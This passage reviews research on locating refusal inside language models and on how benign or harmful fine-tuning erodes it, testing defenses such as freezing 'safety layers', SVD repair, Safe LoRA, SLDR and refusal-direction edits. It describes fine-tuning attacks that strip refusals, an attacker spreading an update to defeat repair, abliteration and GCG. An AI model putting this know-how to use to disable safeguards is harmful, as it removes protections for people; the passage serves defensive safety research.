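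Li, Su and colleagues tested four methods: the weight scores of Wei and colleagues, the neurons of Zhao and colleagues, the safety layers, and NLSR, which selects weights inside a LoRA update trained for safety. For the methods that select weights or neurons, they ran the search on ten sets of harmful requests, nine of them drawn from one large collection. They measured the agreement between the resulting regions $S_1,\dots,S_{10}$ by intersection over union (IoU):

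$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_{10}|}{|S_1\cup S_2\cup\dots\cup S_{10}|}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) of the regions is the number of weights that appear in all of them divided by the number that appear in at least one. It equals 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if no weight is in all of them. Suppose one search selects weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another selects 3, 4, 5 and 6. They share two of six weights, so the IoU is 0.33. Adding a region can never raise the IoU. If a third search selects 4, 5, 6 and 7, only weight 4 is in all three regions, and the IoU falls to 1/7, or 0.14.

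Li, Su and colleagues then found the weights most important for ordinary requests and excluded them from every region. In the example with two searches, suppose weight 3 is also important for ordinary requests. Without it, the regions share one weight out of five, and the IoU drops from 0.33 to 0.2. The table gives the ranges over the models and thresholds they tested. SNIP is the gradient-based score described above, and Wanda combines the size of a weight with the size of its input.

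| Method | What it selects | IoU | IoU without general-ability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in a LoRA update | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The low NLSR figures are the hardest to interpret. A LoRA update is a product $BA$, and different pairs of matrices can have the same product. For example, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ changes every entry but leaves the update unchanged. Two training runs could therefore teach the same behavior and still differ in which entries are largest.

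Li, Su and colleagues reproduced the layer method's results only in part. The gap between harmful and harmless requests opened in the same middle layers for all ten sets, but they could not reproduce the exact boundaries. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so they used GPT-4 as a judge and confirmed that its labels agreed closely with a person's. Their refusal count for the unmodified Llama 2 still did not match the published one. With other sets of alarming but harmless questions, the count for Llama 2 peaked at several upper boundaries, including layers 16, 20, 24 and 29.

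### No stable region, or no good way to find it

The overlaps are low compared with a perfect score but far above chance, so the searches find something consistent. If each of ten regions were a random 1 percent of the weights, almost certainly no weight would appear in all ten. With SNIP, when each region was the top 1 percent of weights in Llama 2-Chat 7B, the IoU was 0.29. The union is at least as large as any one region, so at least 29 percent of every region was common to all ten.

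It is less clear how much of this common part is specific to refusal. Excluding the top 2 percent of weights for ordinary requests lowered the IoU from 0.29 to 0.18, so general-ability weights made up a good part of the overlap. Li, Su and colleagues also cite Ponkshe and colleagues (2025), who found no clear evidence of a set of directions that serves only safety.

The regions also changed with the subject matter of the requests. For the safety neurons of Llama 3 8B, with general-ability neurons excluded, adding the last of the nine similar sets lowered the IoU by only 3.3 percent. When Li, Su and colleagues instead finished with the original authors' set, whose content differed slightly, the IoU dropped by 23.7 percent. In another test, each set covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. The correlation between how close two sets were in meaning and how similar their regions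 were was 0.51 to 0.77 with SNIP and Wanda, but only 0.12 to 0.28 for safety neurons.

One explanation is that no fixed region exists. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that a model may use different weights for different requests, or that other weights may take over when some are blocked. Both the dependence on subject matter and the strong interaction between blocks in the Llama transplants fit this view.

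The other explanation is that the weights that carry refusal are less distinct from the rest than the methods make them appear. If thousands of weights each contribute about equally to the refusal direction, small differences in the data will determine which of them make the top 1 percent. Two searches could then select different weights with the same function. IoU cannot detect this because it compares the positions of weights, not their functions. A better test would remove the region found with one set of requests and measure refusal on another. Li, Su and colleagues leave the link between overlap and function to future work, and they do not dispute that earlier methods worked in their original test settings.

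The direction that Arditi and colleagues found still controlled refusal on requests they had not used to find it. The layers where harmful and harmless requests separate also stayed the same across ten sets. Refusal therefore seems to have a fairly stable place in a model's activations and a rough location among its layers, but no one has identified a stable list of individual weights that carry it.

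This makes defense harder than attack. An attacker needs only one set of weights whose removal disables refusal, even if another search would have found a different set, but a defender who freezes weights to protect refusal needs to know every such set, including any that later training could create.

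## Losing refusal after training on a hundred harmless examples

A developer who fine-tunes a chat model for ordinary purposes can accidentally weaken its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Llama 2-Chat 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular instruction data with no harmful content. They then tested each model on 330 harmful instructions and measured the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge graded as most harmful. One pass over Alpaca, a set of 52,000 everyday instructions with answers from a language model, raised this share from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5. After training on Dolly, a similar dataset, the shares were 12.1 percent for Llama and 23.9 percent for GPT-3.5.

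Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of refusal worse. Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 still reached 21.8 percent with 250 of them and 22.1 percent with 1,000. Qi and colleagues suggested two causes but tested neither. The new training may overwrite the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or learning to be helpful may work against learning to refuse.

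Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found much larger losses after only 100 examples and proposed a different cause. They think the model still recognizes harmful requests, but the last step that turns recognition into refusal fails.

### The collapse and its cost

Guo and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each in its original form and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. Before the harmless fine-tuning, the original models gave harmful answers to 6 to 7 percent of HEx-PHI prompts, and the versions with extra safety training gave none. Five passes over 100 random Alpaca examples (25 weight updates) raised the rate to between 59.6 and 85.7 percent, with the highest rate in the Llama version trained on 256 safety examples. Fine-tuning on Dolly had a similar effect, and so did fine-tuning on Alpaca for a Llama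 model whose safety training had used direct preference optimization.

General ability fell less, though the original Llama model's MMLU score still dropped from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. The Qwen models lost 3 to 5 points. After 5,000 examples, the Llama models scored 28 to 31 percent, little better than guessing, so this training was harsh enough to ruin them for most uses. Gentler training does less damage to refusal. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), a learning rate one-fifth as high left attack success on Qwen3-8B at 13.9 percent, even after training on the riskiest part of Dolly.

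### What Fisher sharpness measures

To find out what had changed inside the model, Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive its refusals were to small changes in the weights. They took 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. For each pair, the gradient $g_i$ of the refusal's log-probability shows how fast the refusal becomes more or less likely as each weight in a matrix changes. The empirical Fisher matrix averages the products of these gradients with themselves:

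$$\widehat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^{\top}$$

The largest eigenvalue of $\widehat{F}$ is the sharpness, which is the average squared rate of change along the most sensitive direction. Suppose a weight matrix has two weights, and two requests give the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). Then $\widehat{F}$ has 4.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sharpness is 4.5 and the first direction accounts for 90 percent of the total sensitivity. When sharpness is high, a small step along the most sensitive direction can change the refusal a lot.

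Before the extra safety training, the strongest directions held 49 percent of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27 percent for correct answers to science questions. The safety training then reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples made the middle layers flatter still, but increased the sharpness of the last layer's down projection by a factor of 11.2. In a model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning increased it by a factor of only 1.2. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on harmless examples makes the refusal step near the output fragile but has little effect on general knowledge.

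Sharpness may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The gradient is always computed on a fixed refusal, and it tends to grow as the model assigns that refusal a lower probability. A model that has stopped refusing will therefore tend to look sharper, whatever made it stop. Science accuracy fell much less, from 90.9 to 77.4 percent in Llama, so sharpness would be expected to rise less there. This effect alone does not explain why the middle layers became flatter, so the contrast between middle and late layers may still be informative.

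### Patching the last layer

Guo and colleagues next compared activations in the Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples before and after the Alpaca training. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer directly into token scores. The refusal margin is the highest score of any refusal token minus the highest score of any compliance token. Before the Alpaca training, the margin was positive in the late layers. Afterward, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

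They then used activation patching at the position where the answer begins. If $m$ is the final refusal margin, the effect of copying one layer's output from the safe model into the damaged one is

$$\frac{m_{\mathrm{patched}} - m_{\mathrm{damaged}}}{m_{\mathrm{safe}} - m_{\mathrm{damaged}}}$$

For example, if the margin is −4 in the damaged model and 6 in the safe one, a patch that brings it to 1 has an effect of 0.5. Copying the last layer's output from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9 percent of the margin. Copying in the other direction made the safe model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

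That conclusion goes further than the test allows. The residual stream after the last layer contains everything the layers have written, and only a normalization and the conversion into token scores follow. Replacing it replaces almost the whole computation of the first token, so we would expect an effect near 100 percent wherever the damage is. The smaller effects at earlier layers are more informative. They show that the later layers of the damaged model, or what those layers read from other positions, overrode the copied refusal signal. This suggests that the failure is in the later part of the network, but it doesn't identify a single layer. It also need not conflict with the weight transplants that pointed to layers 8 to 11, because the layers where refusal forms can differ from those where it fails.

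### Recognizing harm without refusing

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* provides better evidence that models still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning. It covers 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the original models' activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer, which is part of the standard text that marks the model's turn.

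At the end of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. But just before the answer, the median distance between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to 38 percent of its original size in versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87 percent in versions that still refused. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

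These results agree with those of Guo and colleagues on what fails, but not on where in the model it fails. The two groups of models began to differ between 30 and 69 percent of the way up the layers, and in five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point. Recognition was also slightly weaker on requests from unfamiliar sources, where the distance at the end of the request fell to 84 percent. As with Llama 2's attention heads, the model may not use the information that a classifier can detect.

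Guo and colleagues found further support in how easily refusal came back. After training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought attack success back to zero, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. That is very little data for teaching a model to recognize many kinds of harm. However, they tested the recovered models on general knowledge and reading, not on harmless requests that sound harmful, so zero attack success could also mean that the models had learned to refuse too much.

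Without further training, starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the Llama version trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the version trained on 10,000. This drop is weaker evidence that anything from safety training survived, because starting with an apology makes even base models refuse. The phrase worked far better in the model with more safety training, which is stronger evidence.

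### LoRA and flatness-seeking training

If sharp directions near the output make refusal vulnerable, training that avoids sharp changes should protect it. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA at rank 32 and ASAM (adaptive sharpness-aware minimization). At each step, ASAM shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the training loss, then updates them using the gradient there. This favors regions where small weight changes have little effect on the loss. The table gives attack success rates in percent after training on Alpaca.

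| Model | Full, 100 | LoRA, 100 | ASAM, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 | ASAM, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 75.4 | 2.4 | 63.3 | 71.2 | 44.8 | 68.5 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 85.7 | 24.5 | 77.6 | 74.8 | 58.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6 | 11.0 | 42.1 | 67.6 | 31.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen, original | 63.6 | 4.5 | 32.7 | 57.9 | 9.1 | 60.3 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 72.4 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 69.4 | 21.2 | 52.1 |
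| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5 | 2.5 | 24.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 | 34.2 |

LoRA prevented most of the early loss of refusal, and ASAM helped much more on Qwen than on Llama. With 5,000 examples, LoRA's protection weakened in every model, though it still did better than full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues think both methods initially limit sharp changes near the output, but many small changes eventually add up.

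The LoRA runs may have trained the model less. After 100 examples, the original Llama's MMLU score was almost unchanged with LoRA, at 68.2 percent, but fell to 55.0 percent with full fine-tuning. LoRA's learning rate was four times that of full fine-tuning, but the best rate is about ten times, according to Thinking Machines Lab, as cited in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

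The study of 138 models allows a fairer comparison, since it used that tenfold ratio and 200 updates for both methods. On three instruction datasets, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34 to 59 percent of harmful requests after LoRA and 54 to 84 percent after full fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B complied with 23 to 34 percent after LoRA and 41 to 71 percent after full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore seems to protect refusal somewhat when the data is harmless, but much less than it appeared to in the runs with 100 examples. The advantage may not come from low rank alone, because the adapters also covered only the attention modules. In the LLaVA comparison, where a few harmful examples had slipped into the data, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning.

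Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of why limiting an update may only delay the loss of safety. The gradient changes as the weights move, and under the theory's assumptions this bends the path of harmless training toward the directions that safety depends on. A random update would almost entirely miss them. If safety depends on 10 directions among a billion, such an update puts on average only one part in 100 million of its squared length into them. Under the theory, movement along these directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the loss of safety at least with its fourth power, so doubling the training time multiplies the lower bound on that loss by 16.

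The law holds only early in training and only if the bending occurs, which the theory assumes rather than derives. The gradual losses under LoRA are compatible with the law. Full fine-tuning had already done most of its damage by 100 examples, which probably puts it outside the range the theory covers.

### Gradient conflict

An older explanation blames particular training examples. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, start from what one weight update on a harmless example $z$ does to the loss on a harmful example $z'$. With learning rate $\eta$, the loss falls by approximately

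$$\eta\,\langle \nabla \ell(z), \nabla \ell(z')\rangle$$

When the gradients of a harmless answer and a harmful one point in similar directions, training on the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more likely. Luxi He and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were closest to those of harmful answers and furthest from those of refusals. Training Llama 2-Chat 7B on them raised the attack success rate to 66.5 percent, compared with 13.0 percent for random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or math problems.

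Guo and colleagues tested this explanation by training on the examples with the least conflict. They used one ranking based on He and colleagues' work and another by Guan and colleagues (2025). The table gives attack success rates in percent for the Llama models.

| Model | Random 100 | Least conflict (He) | Least conflict (Guan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
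| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Avoiding conflict lowered the rate in five of six comparisons, but never below 52 percent. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how much refusal a model loses but is not needed for the loss. They also state that the examples with the most conflict did comparable damage, but give no figures.

However, the first ranking is a poor test because it appears to compare each example only with harmful answers, and He and colleagues had found that this misorders the data. When they ranked Alpaca that way, the lowest 100 examples produced 53.1 percent attack success. When they also took refusals into account, the lowest 100 produced only 3.8 percent. Guo and colleagues' low-conflict examples may therefore have conflicted with refusal. Their results with Guan and colleagues' ranking support their conclusion better.

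Even a random set of Alpaca examples may conflict with refusal, because the model does what the user asks in nearly all of them. The study of 138 models fits this explanation. LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs on the seven main models, while training on math and medical questions mostly left it intact. The activations just before the answer also moved considerably in the models that kept refusing, so a change in activations alone does not destroy refusal. The kind of data matters, but Guo and colleagues compared only subsets of one instruction dataset. Which kind is dangerous may depend on the model, since He and colleagues found random math problems more damaging to Llama 2 than random instructions.

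The size of the loss also varies for reasons that nobody has isolated. Training on a hundred random Alpaca examples led to an attack success rate of 13 percent in Llama 2 and about 75 percent in Llama 3.1, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. The harmful requests and the judges also differed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns that such comparisons are difficult, partly because researchers usually run each experiment once with fixed settings.

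### Similarity between safety data and task data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) looks instead at the original safety training. The researchers propose that refusal breaks more easily when the safety data resembles the later task data, because the safety training then covers only a narrow range. To test this, they trained base Llama 2 models to follow instructions and added safety examples whose internal representations were either close to or far from those of a later task.

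After training on 5,000 safety examples, the 7B model gave harmful answers to about 7 percent of requests. Training on Alpaca raised this to 44.7 percent with the most similar safety data, 41.3 percent with random data and 39.7 percent with the least similar. Similarity accounts for about 5 points of a rise of more than 30. The largest such gap on a harmless task was 10.3 points, for a 13B model trained on dialogue summaries, but the model with the least similar data still gave harmful answers to 70 percent of requests.

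Guo and colleagues did not measure similarity, so their subsets cannot test this account directly. Their safety data paired highly toxic requests with refusals and looked nothing like Alpaca on the surface, yet refusal still collapsed. The amount of safety data made more difference in both studies. In Hsiung and colleagues' 7B model, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca fell from 56.3 percent with 1,000 random safety examples to 32.3 percent with the full set of about 7,700. In Guo and colleagues' Llama model, increasing the number of safety examples from 256 to 10,000 lowered the rate from 85.7 to 59.6 percent.

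## Freezing or repairing the located layers: a test on six models

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could freeze the layers that matter most for refusal and train only the others. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposed this defense, called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT). The paper's first version, *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024), describes the danger as fine-tuning on ordinary data or on non-malicious backdoor data. An attacker would use harmful data and might know which layers are frozen. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested freezing against such an attacker.

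The test used six open chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Two are built on Llama 3.1 8B (Meta's chat version and Tulu 3), two are OLMo 2 models, and the others are Qwen2.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B. They come from only four families, so any pattern across models rests on four independent cases. The attack was LoRA training on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, with three runs at each size.

Lee and colleagues scored the answers to AdvBench requests in two ways. The refusal rate counts fluent answers with a stock refusal phrase near the start, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The two scores differed on 9,653 of about 91,000 answers. In 92 percent of these cases, Llama Guard labeled the answer safe even though it had no refusal phrase.

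### The layer from which refusal returns

The researchers used activation patching to find the layers to freeze. They copied one layer's output from the original model into the attacked one, for the request and for every new token of the answer. If the attacked model then refuses, the layers above the patched one can still turn the original model's output into a refusal, so the damage that stopped the model from refusing must lie at or below the patched layer.

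In three runs on Llama after 100 harmful examples, refusal returned abruptly between layers 12 and 15. Patching layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5 percent of requests, while patching layer 15 restored it on 77 to 91 percent. Patching the last layer gave 92 to 96 percent, the same as the original model. The transition depth is the first tested layer that achieves at least half of this maximum. It was 15 in all three of these runs and averaged 17 in a separate set. It also depended on the attack, averaging 12 after five examples.

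In a control, values from a harmless request restored refusal on at most 10 percent of harmful requests, so the patch was not simply disrupting the attacked model. In the middle layers, values from a different harmful request restored refusal at about half the maximum rate, so the patch carries both a general signal to refuse and something specific to the request.

As in the study of 138 fine-tuned models, a classifier trained on the original model's activations still ranked most of the harmful requests above harmless ones after the attack. This doesn't show that safety training survived, because base models without safety training separated the same requests almost as well. They scored 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the chat models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

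### Freezing up to the transition

Lee and colleagues then repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples while freezing every layer from the bottom up to about the transition depth. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the top instead. The table gives percentages, with ranges over three runs. "Unsafe" is the share of answers that Llama Guard labeled unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal, original | Refusal, frozen | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, frozen | Unsafe, control |
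|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

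Refusals disappeared in every model despite the freeze. Measured by Llama Guard, the freeze still helped on all six models, while the control mostly did not. The share of the attacked models' answers that contained no refusal phrase but were safe according to Llama Guard rose from 7 percent without the freeze to 30 percent with it. These answers were fluent, and two thirds of them warned that the request was illegal or unethical. When asked to teach people how to bully others online, for example, the Llama model replied that it is best to be kind. But the benefit was small on Llama, and even on OLMo 2 13B, where it was largest, between a quarter and two thirds of the answers were still unsafe.

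The result does not depend on LoRA. When the researchers fully fine-tuned Llama's unfrozen layers, refusal again fell to 0 or 1 percent, and 67 to 85 percent of answers were unsafe.

They also froze the exact layers that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* lists for Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, these models refused between 0 and 19 percent of requests, compared with more than 92 percent before. None of the four clearly refused more often with the published layers frozen than with an equally wide control band frozen higher up. The best case was Gemma, which refused 12 to 19 percent of requests with the published layers frozen and 4 to 15 percent with the control band frozen. Llama 2 refused more often with the control band frozen. The protection therefore does not extend to direct attacks, which is consistent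 with the original SPPFT results because those came from milder data.

### How the damage moved

To see how the attack had succeeded, the researchers repeated the patching on the Llama models trained with frozen layers. The transition stayed at layer 15 when layers 0 to 5 were frozen. It moved to layer 27 or 28 when layers 0 to 17 were frozen, and to layer 29 or 30 when layers 0 to 23 were frozen.

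Some of this movement is unavoidable because the frozen layers are identical in the original and the attacked model. Patching them changes nothing, so the transition has to lie above them. The useful measurement is how far above them it lies. In Llama, the transition was ten layers above the frozen region, and patches at layers 18, 21 and 24 had almost no effect. In the other five models, it was between two and nine layers above.

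Patching in the opposite direction supported the same conclusion. When the researchers copied layer 28 of the attacked Llama into the original model, refusal fell from about 94 percent to zero. Copying the same layer from a model with harmless fine-tuning left refusal at 78 to 85 percent.

Without a freeze, the attack also changed layers 18 to 31, but those layers still produced refusals when they received healthy values from layer 15. When the lower layers were frozen, training changed the upper layers more, and they suppressed refusal on their own. As more layers were frozen, the total update shrank to 55 percent of its unrestricted size, while the average change per trainable matrix grew by 57 percent. Patching had correctly identified where one attack did its damage, but other layers could do the same damage when the identified layers were frozen.

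Lee and colleagues then froze everything except the last layer. Refusal rates still fell to 13 percent or less on Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi, but OLMo 2 7B kept refusing 66 to 73 percent of requests and OLMo 2 13B kept refusing 90 to 96 percent. None of the 13B model's answers were unsafe. The experiments do not show why the OLMo models differ from the others.

In these extreme cases, missing refusal phrases were also a less reliable sign of unsafe answers. With one trainable layer, Qwen almost never refused, but at most 3 percent of its answers were unsafe, compared with 45 to 62 percent for Llama. Freezing nearly every layer may therefore limit harm in some models, but it also leaves a customer very little to train, and the researchers did not test how well a model could learn a task that way.

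Attacking the bottom layers was more dangerous. With only layers 0 to 3 trainable, refusal fell to 32 percent or less on all six models, and 50 to 95 percent of answers were unsafe. Freezing a band that starts above layer 3 still allows this attack, and the published safety layers start at layer 6 or 11.

### When freezing works

Freezing did protect refusal against very small attacks. With five harmful examples, Llama refused 91 to 96 percent of requests when layers 0 to 17 were frozen, 16 to 24 percent with the control, and at most 5 percent with no freeze. Llama's protection held at ten examples and was gone at 25. After 25 examples, OLMo 2 7B still refused 95 to 98 percent of requests, while Tulu and Qwen kept only part of their refusal.

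The evidence from the other two models is less useful. On Yi, the control protected refusal about as well as freezing the lower layers, so the location of the frozen layers may not matter. On OLMo 2 13B, attacks this small failed even when no layers were frozen.

In practice, a provider is more likely to see harmful examples mixed into ordinary data. The researchers simulated this by fine-tuning Llama on 100 examples, some of them harmful. The table gives percentages.

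| Harmful share of data | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Unsafe, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10 | 74–92 | 8–16 |
| 15 | 0–2 | 8–14 | 42–66 |
| 35 | 0–2 | 0–4 | 64–86 |

The model with frozen layers learned the ordinary task nearly as well as the unrestricted one. Freezing can therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. It does not stop someone who deliberately chooses the share of harmful examples, or someone who has the weights and can train any layer.

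A percentage limit may also be misleading. Five percent of 100 examples is only five examples, and freezing also worked with five examples when all the data was harmful. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 5 percent would be 500, and the experiments give no reason to expect freezing to protect the model with that many.

### Removing the strongest directions of an update

A provider can also try to repair a model after training. The provider has both the original and the fine-tuned weights, so it can always discard the whole update. But a repair is useful only if it restores refusal and keeps what the customer wanted the model to learn.

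Lee and colleagues split the update to each matrix into its singular directions and deleted the two strongest. They first tried this after short LoRA training of the attention matrices alone. Refusal returned to between 76 and 100 percent on Llama and to 100 percent on Tulu, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen. Deleting two random directions never brought it above 26 percent. But random directions hold less of the update, so the strongest ones may matter only because of their size. In a test on three of the models, the repair caused almost no refusals of harmless questions.

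Ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair. When the researchers trained all seven matrices in each layer of Llama rather than only the four in attention, the repaired model regained 74 percent of its original refusal rate instead of 99 percent. Longer training weakened the repair further, as the table shows for the seven-matrix version trained on 100 harmful examples.

| Passes over the data | Average size of update | Share in two strongest directions (%) | Refusal after repair (%) |
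|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 50.4 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.323 | 54.8 | 79 |
| 3 | 0.465 | 59.0 | 71 |
| 5 | 0.614 | 60.1 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.697 | 60.5 | 34 |

The two strongest directions held a slightly larger share of the update's squared strength after longer training, but the repair still got worse, probably because the whole update grew. If an update has size $s$ and these two directions hold a share $p$ of its squared strength, the rest has size $s\sqrt{1-p}$. Using the averages in the table, this gives about 0.14 after one pass and 0.44 after eight, so the repair left about three times as much behind.

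The repair's success also depends on how concentrated the harmful update is. An attacker who knew about the repair trained Llama so that the update spread almost evenly over its 16 available directions. The two strongest directions then held only 15 percent of the squared strength, and deleting them restored no refusal. The part left behind had a size of about 0.21, roughly the same as after two passes of ordinary training, where the repair had brought refusal back to 79 percent. The difference in refusal must therefore come from how the harmful change was distributed, not from its size alone.

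A harmful update is easiest to undo when it is small and a few directions carry most of it. But removing those directions can also remove useful learning. In the extreme case of a rank-two update, deleting two directions erases everything the model learned from it. The researchers saw a milder loss when they repaired Llama models trained on mixtures of harmful and ordinary data. They restored refusal by removing between one and four directions. The repaired models kept 98 percent of the improvement in predicting reference answers, but only 28 percent of the improvement in how closely their own answers matched the reference answers.

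### Safe LoRA and two later repairs

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, had proposed an earlier repair that also works on the update alone. They subtract a base model's weights from those of its chat version. The difference $V$ contains everything that instruction and safety training changed in a matrix. They then project the LoRA update $\Delta W$ onto the output directions of $V$, which removes the parts that point elsewhere. Because projecting every matrix would damage the customer's task, they replace an update with its projection $C\,\Delta W$ only if the two are sufficiently different:

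$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\; C\,\Delta W\rangle}{\|\Delta W\|\,\|C\,\Delta W\|} < \tau$$

The left side is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Suppose instruction and safety training changed a matrix's output only along the first of two axes. Projecting the update (3, 4) onto that axis gives (3, 0), with a similarity of 0.6. Projecting (1, 4) gives (1, 0), with a similarity of 0.24. At a threshold of 0.35, the method would keep the first update and replace the second.

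On Llama 2 7B, training on 100 harmful examples raised attack success from 3.03 to 95.76 percent, and projecting all the updates returned it to 3.03 percent. Hsu and colleagues also trained on a mix of the harmful examples and 1,000 dialogue summaries. Projecting only 7 matrices, about 11 percent of those trained, then lowered attack success from 45 to 9 percent and reduced summary quality by less than one point. On Llama 3 8B, they had to project about 35 percent of the matrices, which lowered attack success from 21 to 10 percent.

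In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) repair a model with further training in two layers. They choose the layers with a scaling test like the one that located the safety layers, but they scale one layer at a time and note whether strengthening it raises or lowers the number of refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening layer 13 increased refusals the most, and strengthening layer 12 reduced them the most. After the customer's training, they train a LoRA adapter on these two layers with 100 harmful requests and safe answers. A router compares the internal representation of each new request with those of known harmful and harmless requests, and switches the adapter on only if the new request looks harmful.

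The repaired Llama gave almost no unsafe answers, even after far more harmful training than it took for freezing to fail. After training on 1,000 examples, all harmful, 36.7 percent of answers were unsafe without the repair and 0.2 percent with it. When 10 percent of the examples were harmful, the repair lowered the rate from 11.4 percent to zero without changing accuracy on the customer's task.

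The third method reverses abliteration. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, add the original model's refusal direction $r$ to the weights of one layer in the fine-tuned model:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\Pi W$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and $\Pi$ keeps only the output directions that the layer uses most on harmful requests. The edit needs no training and is meant to have little effect on harmless requests, because less of the layer's output on them lies in the directions that $\Pi$ keeps. Abliteration subtracts a similar term, $rr^{\top}W$.

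Chhabra and colleagues tested the method on five public models that other developers had fine-tuned on harmless medical, legal or financial data. The success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string to the prompt, fell from 36 to 0 percent on one Gemma 2 model and from 66 to 1 percent on another. It fell from 31 to 6 percent on the medical version of Llama 2 7B, but was still 43 percent on the legal version and 47 percent on the financial version.

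Fine-tuning had moved the layer where the refusal direction was easiest to find, for instance from layer 14 to layer 13 in the medical Llama. In a simpler version of the edit, adding the original direction at the new layer reduced GCG's success rate to 4 percent, compared with 20 percent when it was added at the old layer. Yet layer 13's weights accounted for almost none of the lost refusal signal, which earlier layers no longer supplied. A repair can therefore work at a different layer from the one where the damage occurred.

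Restoring a direction works less reliably after harmful training. When Lee and colleagues added the refusal direction back into the activations of their attacked Llama, it refused at most 37 percent of requests, compared with 92 percent for the original model. The three Llama 2 models that Chhabra and colleagues repaired had kept much more of their refusal, since they all refused plain AdvBench requests even before the edit.

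### Five checks on a defense

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for any defense that relies on locating refusal. Its developers should test the defense against an attacker who knows about it, report the range of attacks it withstands, measure refusals of harmless requests, compare the defense with a control of the same size, and make sure that the defender can tell when the defense has failed.

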